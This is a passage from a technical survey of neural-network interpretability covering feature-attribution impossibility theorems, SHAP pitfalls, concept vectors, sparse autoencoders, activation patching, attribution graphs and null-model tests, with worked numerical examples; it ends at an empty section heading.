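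The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that the existence of alternative models should worry anyone who treats attention as the one faithful explanation, and they defended attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained classifiers and reached a similar position. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but ranking the weights by their gradients often predicted those effects better than ranking by size.

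*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the question as still contested and notes that early studies mostly covered classifiers, not models that generate text. *ICE* (2026) tested attention and gradients on seven language models and counted a win rate below 50% as misleading. In one set of tests, attention in Llama-3.2 scored between 53.2% and 86.4%, depending on the dataset. When the researchers deleted words from English texts, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method fell below 50%. Most of these used gradients, which often gave the highest rank to unimportant words at the start of a sentence. For the three models compared, how closely explanations matched human judgements had almost no correlation with how faithful they were (below 0.04 in size).

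## What can be proved about attribution methods?

A mathematical proof can cover every network of a certain kind, while tests with planted features or small changes to the input cover only the networks that researchers tried. Most theorems about attribution methods show that a whole family of methods can't reliably perform a particular task.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved one of the broadest of these results in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. They showed that any method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing on questions about how a model behaves near an input.

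### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose a model has a single feature t, the baseline is t = 0 and the input is t = 1. Compare these two models:

- f(t) = t
- g(t) = 3t up to t = 0.5, and 2 − t after it

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, t = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output halfway, t = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Output at the input, t = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of t | 1 | 1 |
| Output just past the input, t = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

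Since there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the whole change in output, which is 1 for both models. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes of g, which are 3 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second, and gets 1. Yet f is rising at the input and g is falling. If t were an applicant's income and the output a credit score, a pay rise would help the applicant under f and harm them under g. The applicant couldn't learn from any complete attribution whether a pay rise would help or harm them.

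### The theorem and its proof

With more than one feature, completeness fixes only the total, so the proof also needs linearity. Suppose a model adds up separate functions of single features:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

By linearity, feature i then gets the attribution it would get if gᵢ were the whole model. By completeness, this is gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ), where x′ is the baseline. If the baseline is a set of inputs, the average of gᵢ over the set replaces gᵢ(x′ᵢ).

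Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. One hypothesis might be that the output falls when income rises slightly, and the other that it rises. The user sees the attributions and picks one of the two, perhaps partly at random. Two probabilities describe how well this works in the worst case:

- **Sensitivity** (in the statistical sense, unrelated to gradients) is the lowest probability of answering "rises" among all the models for which that is true.
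- **Specificity** is the lowest probability of answering "falls" among all the models for which that is true.

A user who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. According to the theorem, no way of reading the attributions can beat this kind of guessing:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the question must concern the model's behaviour in some neighbourhood of the input, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with different behaviour outside. The class of piecewise linear functions, which includes g, is rich enough, and ReLU networks can represent these functions.

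The proof generalises the example:

1. Take one model that rises near the input and one that falls, each a sum of functions of single features.
2. Leave both models unchanged near the input. Alter them near the baseline until gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ) is the same in both models for every feature.
3. The two models now have identical attributions, so the user answers "rises" with the same probability p for both.
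4. The sensitivity is therefore at most p and the specificity at most 1 − p, which gives the inequality.

The second step of the argument can fail if the user knows more about the model. If the user knows that the output never falls as income rises, g is impossible and the user can trust a positive attribution. The theorem therefore limits what someone can learn from attributions when they know little else about the model.

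### When the sign misleads

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. It is 1 for f and −1 for g, and as long as it isn't zero, its sign gives the right answer for small enough changes to the input. If the slope is s and changes by at most L per unit of input, the sign is right for every change smaller than 2|s|/L. With a slope of 0.5 and L = 10, that limit is 0.1. Users rarely know L for a deep network, so they can't tell how far to trust the gradient.

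A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often complete attributions mislead in practice, because training might favour simple models for which they work. But attributions can also mislead for smooth functions, without a sharp corner like the one in g. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the attribution for the polynomial 3t − 2t² is 1, although the polynomial peaks at t = 0.75 and has a slope of −1 at the input.

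### Asking the model directly

A user with a precise question can often answer it by running the model. Two runs, at t = 1 and t = 1.1, are enough to distinguish f from g. With several features, the effect of one may depend on the others, so the user has to try many combinations near the input. Trying every combination of three values for each of ten features takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, although a random sample may be enough for an approximate answer.

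Thousands of runs take little compute for a small model on tabular data but a lot for a large language model, and another question may require thousands more. Like removal methods, direct queries can also produce off-distribution inputs if the features can't vary independently in reality. Their advantage is that the user must state which changes matter and can then estimate the error of the answer, whereas an attribution comes with neither a range of changes nor an error estimate.

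### Approximations in different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* explains why different methods can give different answers for the same prediction. It shows that eight methods all fit a linear model to the network, but on different inputs. Some match the network's outputs and others match its slopes:

| Method | Inputs used for the fit | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
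| Plain gradient | The input plus very slight noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | The input plus noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled down very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | The input with features removed, mostly few at a time | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | The input with features removed, using Shapley weights | Outputs |
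| Occlusion | The input with single features varied | Outputs |

For the function g, the plain gradient at t = 1 corresponds to the line 2 − t. This line matches g exactly from t = 0.5 to t = 1 but gives 2 at the baseline, where the output is 0. Integrated Gradients gives an attribution of 1, which corresponds to the line t. This line matches g exactly at both ends but gives 0.5 at t = 0.5, where the output is 1.5.

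The paper's "no free lunch" theorem generalizes this. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in some other neighbourhood. The proof finds an input where the linear model has an error of at least d and builds a neighbourhood around it. For g with t between 0 and 1, the best line is t + 0.5, which is off by 0.5 at t = 0, 0.5 and 1, so d = 0.5. If the network is linear, d is zero and the theorem does not rule out one explanation being accurate everywhere.

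The paper turns this exception into a rule for choosing methods, requiring the explanation of a linear network to recover that network. For f = 3a − 2b with continuous inputs, the explanation should report the coefficients 3 and −2. The rule is reasonable for users who want sensitivities, but it would reject a correct list of contributions. The framework also leaves out several methods, including guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, because they don't fit a linear model in this way.

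Even with axioms, a neighbourhood must still be chosen. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for sufficiently smooth models, any suitably smooth method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity equals gradient times input plus a remainder. The remainder can be large. In the earlier example of x² at x = 3, it is −9, equal in size to the whole change in output.

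### Scores that change while probabilities stay the same

Simonyan and colleagues computed their maps from class scores because a class's probability can change even when its score does not. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out the reverse problem. If we add the same function h(x) to the score of every class, the softmax probabilities don't change, because the extra factor cancels:

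e^(S₁ + h) / Σⱼ e^(Sⱼ + h) = e^(S₁) / Σⱼ e^(Sⱼ)

The gradient of each score, however, changes by the gradient of h, which can be anything. Suppose h = 50c, where c is the brightness of a pixel in the corner. If c = 0.1 in the photograph with scores of 5 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", the scores become 10 and 8, and the probability of "dog" is still 88%. The original and modified networks make identical predictions for every photograph, but the derivative of the dog score with respect to the corner pixel is 50 higher in the modified network, so that pixel may now dominate the map.

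Mapping the difference between the dog score and the cat score avoids this particular problem, because h cancels and the map is the same for both networks. A map of the logarithm of the dog probability is also the same for both.

Nobody deliberately adds such a function to an ordinary network, but the usual training objective doesn't discourage one, because it depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore asked why gradient maps of real networks have any recognisable structure. They noted that the scores also define a probability distribution over images, in which a higher dog score means a more typical picture of a dog. They suggested that training happens to bring this distribution close to that of real photographs. The gradient would then show how to make the photograph more typical of its class, which may differ from what the network uses to tell classes apart.

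To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra objective that brought the two distributions closer together. The gradient maps became more structured and did better on explanation tests, but accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. Worsening the match had the opposite effect on the maps. The experiment supports their hypothesis but doesn't show how much of an ordinary network's map arises this way.

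Removal tests that measure how far a class score falls have the same problem, because h affects the result but not the classification. Srinivas and Fleuret recommended measuring probabilities or accuracy instead.

### Advice that changes abruptly

A person refused a loan may want recourse, meaning a change within their power that would improve the decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that providing recourse conflicts with stability. They call a method recourse sensitive if its attributions, read as a direction, always point towards a sufficient change when one is within reach, and robust if its attributions vary continuously with the input.

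Their example is f(x) = x². Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move x by at most 1. From x = 0.2, moving right to 1.2 raises the output from 0.04 to 1.44, and moving left to −0.8 raises it to 0.64, so both directions work, as they do for every x between −0.25 and 0.25. Above 0.25, only moving right works, so the attribution must be positive, and below −0.25 it must be negative. A continuous attribution has to pass through zero somewhere between them, and there it gives the user no direction even though both would work. SmoothGrad gives 2x for this function, which is zero at x = 0.

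Fokkema and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a function exists for any reasonable definition of what the user wants. In their practical example, a program accepts a portrait only if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background is large enough. For one rejected portrait, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, even though darkening or lightening the background would have helped.

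The definition treats an attribution as a direction in which to move, but not every method is designed to give one. For f(x) = e^(−x²) with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives f(x) − 1, which is about −0.98 at x = 2. A user who wants to lower the output and moves left, as the negative sign seems to suggest, will raise it. But −0.98 is correct as a contribution, since the output is that much lower than at the baseline. The example is evidence against using such attributions to decide how to change the input, but not against their accuracy.

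Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority over robustness when the two conflict. A method could avoid the conflict by listing every direction that provides recourse, such as "make the background darker or lighter". Restricting the model can also avoid it. If the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays in the set, each rejected input has a single nearest accepted input. The direction towards that nearest input changes continuously, so it provides recourse and is robust. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but most deep networks don't.

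### What an explanation rules out

The most general of these results is in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (version of November 2026), which examines whether an explanation reveals anything about a model's predictions for other inputs. The user starts with some knowledge about the model, for example that it is a decision tree, which predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. The prediction for one input rules out every tree that gives a different output for that input, and the explanation may rule out more.

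An explanation is informative if this second step can rule out some of the possible patterns of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. Otherwise, it is uninformative.

The paper proves results for gradients and SHAP, and for anchors and counterfactuals, which are explanations but not attributions. An anchor is a rule, such as "applicants with incomes below $20,000 are refused", along with the percentage of cases for which it holds. A counterfactual is a similar input that gets a different decision.

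| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with bounded gradients that change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth, if a closer one may exist | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if it is provably the closest |

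The gradient can be uninformative even when a model is nearly linear. The function 2x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from 2x by more than 0.001, but its slope is 2 + 10 cos(10,000x), which varies between −8 and 12. So a user who knows only that a model is within 0.001 of some straight line can't infer the line's slope from the gradient.

Even for additive models, where SHAP seems most accurate, it can fail to show how the model behaves on other inputs. These models add up separate functions of single features, so the SHAP value of income is exactly the income function's value minus its average. But if that function can be a tree of any depth, its value at $30,000 doesn't constrain its value at $30,001. More explanations don't help, because a sufficiently complicated model can match any finite number of them and still make any predictions on the rest of a random sample. This undermines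 the common practice of averaging many local explanations to understand a model as a whole, unless the user knows something else about the model.

The definition is strict because it counts only models that the user can rule out with certainty. A data scientist may reasonably consider a wildly fluctuating model unlikely, and an explanation might then be good evidence without being proof. The researchers leave such probable conclusions for future work. They also limit their framework to tabular data and accept that uninformative explanations can still help users find bugs or explore data.

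The positive results are also weaker than they may sound. If the slope can change by at most 1,000 per unit, a gradient of 1 guarantees a positive slope only within 0.001 of the input, yet that counts as informative. The practical recommendation is to tell users how complex the model is along with the explanation. For a deep network, this would first require establishing a useful limit on how quickly the gradient changes.

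### Related features

Some negative results concern how a model relates to the world. In Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, some features contained no information about the label but helped a model cancel noise. Statisticians call these suppressor variables. For example, if x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone, the model x₁ − x₂ uses the suppressor x₂ to recover the signal.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* cites proofs that many popular methods, including the plain gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP, give importance to suppressors. The paper counts this as a failure, which it is for a scientist who wants to know which measurements are associated with a disease. But giving x₂ importance is correct as a description of the model, because x₁ − x₂ does use x₂. The paper also lists pixel flipping, a removal test, among the methods that credit suppressors,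 so a removal test would not catch what the paper regards as an error.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are collinear, or very strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it always puts one of the two features first. For example, if a and b are always equal in the data, the models 2a + b and a + 2b make the same predictions, but a faithful ranking puts a first for the first model and b first for the second. In the paper's experiments, the order of two features with equal effects flipped about 50% of the time, however strongly they were correlated. Switching to a different definition of SHAP didn't make the order more stable.

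Despite this instability, an auditor who examines the lender's actual model can rank that model's features correctly. But it is a mistake to treat the ranking as a fact about borrowers, because retraining the model could reverse it.

### Guarantees for a defined task

Researchers have also proved positive results for narrower tasks. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, developed a guarantee that works with any attribution method. The user keeps only the highest-ranked features, then restores randomly chosen others and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The fraction of trials with an unchanged prediction is an estimate of what they call soft stability. By a standard statistical bound, 150 trials put this estimate within 0.1 of the true value with 90% confidence.

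Earlier stability guarantees required heavily smoothed classifiers, which reduced accuracy, and the guarantees were often too conservative to be useful. The new guarantee avoids both problems, but it covers only how the model responds when features reappear. A large random selection of pixels could also be stable, so the guarantee doesn't show that the highlighted features produced the original prediction.

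Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, studied a common shortcut in scientific work. Researchers average the sizes of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and drop the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that this can go wrong even if the feature's SHAP value is exactly zero for every example in the data. They used a function on a ring of data points, but a small table can show the same effect. The entries are a model's outputs, and only the eight combinations in bold occur in the data, all equally often:

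| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | **−1** | 3 | 3 | **−1** |
| x₁ = 1 | **1** | **1** | −3 | −3 |
| x₁ = 2 | 3 | **−1** | **−1** | 3 |
| x₁ = 3 | −3 | −3 | **1** | **1** |

In the data, the output is −1 when x₁ is even and 1 when x₁ is odd, so it depends only on x₁. We can compute SHAP with independent draws for the example x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0. The average of the whole table is 0 and the average of the first row is 1, so adding x₁ first raises the output by 1. The average of the first column is 0 and the actual output is −1, so adding x₁ second lowers the output by 1. These two effects average to 0, which is the SHAP value of x₁. The value is also 0 for the other seven examples, so a researcher would drop the one feature that determines the output.

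The cancellation depends on the model's outputs for combinations that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore proposed shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that these combinations appear too. In the table, x₁ has a SHAP value of 2 or −2 for each of the other eight combinations, and the average size over all 16 is 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a feature has no effect on the output if the average size of its SHAP values is zero after shuffling, and only a small effect if that average is small.

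They proved a similar guarantee for KernelSHAP, regardless of how well it approximates exact SHAP values. This is unusual, because guarantees for an exact method often don't hold for the software that estimates it. For example, Sarpong and Commey note that KernelSHAP can violate consistency when it uses a finite number of samples.

The new guarantee covers only small averages, which justify dropping a feature. A large average may come entirely from combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. For example, x₂ also has an average of 1 after shuffling, even though x₁ alone is enough to predict the output for every example in the data.

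## Does studying the inside of a network avoid these problems?

An attribution over the input shows where the evidence was, but not what the network computed from it. If a map highlights the wheels of a car, the network may have detected circles, or it may have checked that the wheels were below the windows. Similarly, Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions for the two small networks that compute 3a − 2b in different ways, but anyone who reads their hidden values can tell them apart.

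In a large network, a hidden value is one unlabelled number among many thousands. To use such values in an explanation, researchers have to find out what they represent and which of them affected the output. The second task is another attribution problem, with internal components in place of pixels and words.

### Concepts, units and circuits

TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts from a concept that the user chooses. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user proceeds as follows:

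1. Collect photographs of striped things and a random set of other photographs.
2. Record how one hidden layer responds to each photograph, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the stripes.
3. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate ∇S · v, where ∇S is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations.
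4. Report the fraction of zebra photographs for which the result is positive.

If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the result is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a shift towards stripes would raise the zebra score. If 80 out of 100 photographs give a positive result, the TCAV score is 0.8. This score is a global explanation of the class, and it identifies what the network responds to. But it measures sensitivity, so it can miss a concept whose effect has saturated. The user also has to think of stripes before testing for them. A vector fitted to two random sets of photographs will also produce some score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with many random sets and accepted a concept only if its scores differed from those of random vectors.

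Network dissection, introduced by Bau and colleagues in 2017, starts from a unit and looks for a matching concept. It uses images in which people have labelled the pixels that belong to each concept. For each unit, it marks the area where the response is strongest. It then divides the overlap between this area and the area labelled with a concept by the total area they cover. If the unit's area is 100 pixels, the area labelled "dog" is 150 and they share 50, the ratio is 50/200 = 0.25. The method names the unit after the concept with the highest ratio, if that ratio is high enough.

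Naming a unit doesn't explain how it detects its concept or what the network does with the result. Research on circuits addresses this by studying the weights between units. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and others described a car detector that receives positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its receptive field and from wheel detectors in the lower part. These weights show how the detector uses windows and wheels, which a saliency map doesn't show.

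Many units were hard to label with a single concept. One unit in the image network InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern of activation across several units.

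### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It approximates the activations h of a layer as a sum of learned directions dⱼ, each multiplied by a non-negative amount zⱼ. Training minimises

‖h − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second favours using few directions at a time. Researchers usually call the amounts zⱼ "features", but "latents" avoids confusion with parts of the input.

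Suppose two units represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so neither unit corresponds to a single concept. If the units' activations are (−1, 1.74), the amounts 0, 2 and 0 reproduce them exactly, and only the second concept seems to be present. But the amounts 1, 3 and 1 also reproduce them exactly. The penalty favors the first set because its amounts add up to 2 instead of 5. The autoencoder's result therefore depends on the assumption that few concepts are present at once, as well as on the activations.

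This approach grew quickly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and publishes its interpretability research in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, extracted latents from a single-layer transformer in October 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. To label a latent, researchers typically look at the texts that activate it most, much as Zeiler and Fergus looked at the nine photographs that most activated a filter. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, point out that this evidence is correlational. It shows when a latent is active, but not how it affects the output.

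### Patching activations

Activation patching measures the effect of a component by changing it. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher records the model's activations for the French prompt, then runs the Italian prompt with one component set to its recorded French value. The researcher might measure the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". If this difference is −4 for the Italian prompt and 5 for the French one, and the patch raises it to 2, the component accounts for 6 points of the 9-point gap.

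Patching is a removal method with a carefully chosen replacement. The patched value is one the model computes for a similar prompt, unlike a black square in a photograph. But the combination of a French value with Italian values elsewhere may still be off-distribution.

Patching each component takes a separate run, which is expensive when there are millions of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

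effect of h ≈ (h_French − h_Italian) · ∂m/∂h

Here h is the component's activation, m is the difference between the two scores, and the derivative comes from the Italian run. This is gradient times input with the Italian prompt as the baseline, except that the gradient comes from the baseline instead of the input.

The approximation brings back the saturation problem. Suppose m = 1 − ReLU(1 − h), and h is 0 for the Italian prompt and 2 for the French one. Patching the French value into the Italian run raises m by 1, but the derivative at h = 0 is 1, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2. Patching the Italian value into the French run lowers m by 1, but the derivative at h = 2 is 0, so the estimate is 0.

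Exact patching can miss redundant components, just as deleting "dreadful" from a review that also contains "awful" may barely change the prediction. In some language models, other components even compensate when researchers remove one, which is called self-repair or the hydra effect. Removing a component can therefore have almost no effect even if that component is important in the ordinary run.

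### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, combines latents and attribution to describe the steps a model takes in response to one prompt. It uses a replacement model, in which a transcoder replaces the transformer's MLP layers, the layers between the attention layers that process each token separately. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP layers' output from their input, so its latents represent steps in a calculation.

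For a given prompt, the method holds the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers at the values they had in the original model. The 2022 version of LRP for transformers did the same. With these fixed, each latent's direct effect on a later latent's input is its activation times a constant. For example, an activation of 3 and a constant of 0.5 give a contribution of 1.5. Drawing these contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph from the tokens through the latents to the output. After removing the weak arrows, a researcher groups and labels the remaining latents.

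The graph can show intermediate steps that a map of the input can't. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic found latents for Texas between the input tokens and the answer, "Austin". An attribution over the words would highlight "Dallas" and "capital" whether the model first identified the state as Texas or had memorised the answer.

However, the transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP layers exactly. If a layer's real output is 10 and the transcoder gives 8, the method adds an error term of 2 so that the rest of the calculation matches the original. The error term has arrows leading out but none leading in, because nothing explains where it came from. If an answer depends heavily on error terms, the graph accounts for only part of it. Since the error terms guarantee that the replacement gives the same output as the original for that prompt, this match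 is no evidence that the graph is correct.

Even a transcoder with a small error may misrepresent how the network computes its output. A transcoder trained on the network with hidden units for 3a and −2b could reproduce its output perfectly with latents for a − b and 2a − b. The graph would then describe a calculation the network never did. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, studies failures of this kind. Researchers therefore test a graph by changing the corresponding activations in the original model and checking whether the later latents and the answer change as expected from the graph.

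Attribution graphs also treat attention weights as fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. Anthropic published a method for adding this explanation to the graphs in the same month. Each graph is still a local explanation that covers one prompt, and a similar prompt may produce a different graph.

### SHAP applied to latents

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether an ordinary attribution method can identify the latents that matter. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents for its seventh layer. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell from the latents whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. One probe was linear and the other had a hidden layer. They then used SHAP to assign each latent an importance for the probe's output.

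To measure a latent's real effect, the researchers increased its activation at the last token and recorded how GPT-2's own score for "wonderful" changed relative to its score for "awful". They did this for the 116 latents that were active in at least 5% of sentences and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe. The table gives the rank correlations between each attribution and the measured effects:

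| Attribution | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, probe with a hidden layer | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP was modestly informative about the size of a latent's effect. Neither of its correlations with the effect's direction was statistically significant, so it didn't show whether a latent made GPT-2 more positive or more negative.

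The result for direction is partly due to averaging. For the linear probe, the SHAP value of latent j in one sentence is wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), where wⱼ is its weight, xⱼ its activation and μⱼ its average activation in 100 reference sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these values over 2,000 other sentences from the same dataset. The average of xⱼ should be close to μⱼ, so the sign of the average SHAP value depends largely on chance. If wⱼ is 2, the average of xⱼ is 0.29 and μⱼ is 0.30, the average SHAP value is −0.02, although a higher activation always raises the probe's output. The weights don't have this problem, and they predicted direction much better.

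SHAP values for individual sentences did a little better than averaged values. The researchers compared them with the effect of switching off each active latent in the same sentence. Taking direction into account, the average correlation was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the other probe, whereas both correlations were negative when the values were averaged.

The test also measures more than SHAP's faithfulness to the probes. Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP to explain the probes but measured effects on GPT-2, so a perfectly faithful explanation would fail the test if the probe relied on a latent that GPT-2 ignores. They chose this design deliberately, because people who use probes usually want to learn about the language model.

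Two other findings match results from input attribution. For the probe with a hidden layer, the rank correlations among SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient times input were between 0.42 and 0.80, so the methods agreed with each other more than with the measured effects. The researchers also edited sentences to create known changes in sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause, a latent that had changed outranked one that had not 79% of the time. When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, this fell to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Similarly, maps of photographs had shown the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

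A latent's downstream connections may be a better guide. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary report that they predict which latents will steer a model's behaviour.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of its brain that predicted the emotional content. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared predictive by chance.

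*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) argues that research on the inside of networks has the same weakness. The 2018 randomisation tests found plausible saliency maps for random networks, and later studies found readable latents, circuits and accurate probes in networks that had learned nothing. The paper uses the term "dead salmon" for a case where researchers run a complete analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation.

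The paper's own experiments concern probes. In one, linear probes used BERT's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, although the later layers showed a rising trend. In another experiment, probes predicted parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers beat the random networks.

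A probe on a random network can still predict sentiment because the network scrambles the words of a review without erasing them. The probe can learn, for example, that "dreadful" goes with negative reviews. Comparing a probe's accuracy with guessing therefore can't show whether a network such as BERT computed the sentiment or the information was already in its input.

The paper therefore asks researchers to compare every finding with a null model, a version of the network in which the supposed mechanism can't exist. It gives a simple test. Apply the method to B null models, count how many do at least as well as the real network, and calculate

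p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

With 20 null models and a count of zero, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The null models can be completely random networks, networks with one random block, or networks from an early stage of training, and each kind tests a different claim. For example, when the researchers probed a small language model for the locations of places, they kept the learned word vectors and randomised only the layers above. The word vectors alone contained much of the geography, and only the final layers of the trained model clearly added to it.

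### Too little evidence, or too many causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes beating a null model as a minimal test, because even a real finding may fit more than one explanation. One of the two reasons it gives is underspecification, which means there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. For example, we can't tell from inputs and outputs alone which of the two networks for 3a − 2b produced them, or from the activations (−1, 1.74) alone whether the amounts are 0, 2 and 0 or 1, 3 and 1. The paper proposes restricting which explanations count, as the autoencoder's penalty does.

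Overdetermination means that several causes are each sufficient for the same result. The paper gives the example of a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two hidden units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher looking for the circuit might switch off B, find that the output is still correct, and conclude that A is the circuit. If they switched off A instead, they would conclude that B is the circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable.

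Setting a unit to 1 when X is 0 does help:

| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction if A is the circuit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction if B is the circuit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction if both are | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both units predicts every output. Activation patching reveals this because it gives A the value it would have for the other input. The remedy for overdetermination is therefore to test more interventions, rather than to narrow the set of possible explanations, as with underspecification. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations. If none can, the paper recommends reporting all of the explanations, for example "either unit is enough", instead of picking one.

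The paper also proposes that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. This resembles Shanklin and colleagues' view that the purpose of an attribution determines the test, but it also covers questions about internal components. Researchers with access to the inside of a network still have to make these choices, but they can answer more questions, because they can set A to 1 while X is 0, which they couldn't do by changing the input.

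### Understanding the whole network

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to explain. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) traces the most ambitious aim to a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that people who could look inside models might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Developers currently find jailbreaks only by trial and error.

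In November 2026, researchers at the company Goodfire argued that this aim is more realistic than it had seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata objects that an autoencoder is a second model, so people who study its latents are no longer studying the network itself. Cammarata helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition and now thinks its discoverers misread it. On this view, units that seem to mix unrelated concepts mostly began with one concept and expanded to related ones. For example, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

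Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that removing the weakest 92.2% of MLP unit activations in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. An AI agent then wrote short descriptions of individual units. Using a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the unit would fire in a given passage. This test used random text for comparison, which made it easier than a test with passages on closely related topics.

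These results weaken the case for autoencoders, but they don't remove the problem of overdetermination. In the network with units A and B, each unit has an accurate one-word description, but there is still no single answer to which one caused the output.

### Measuring usefulness

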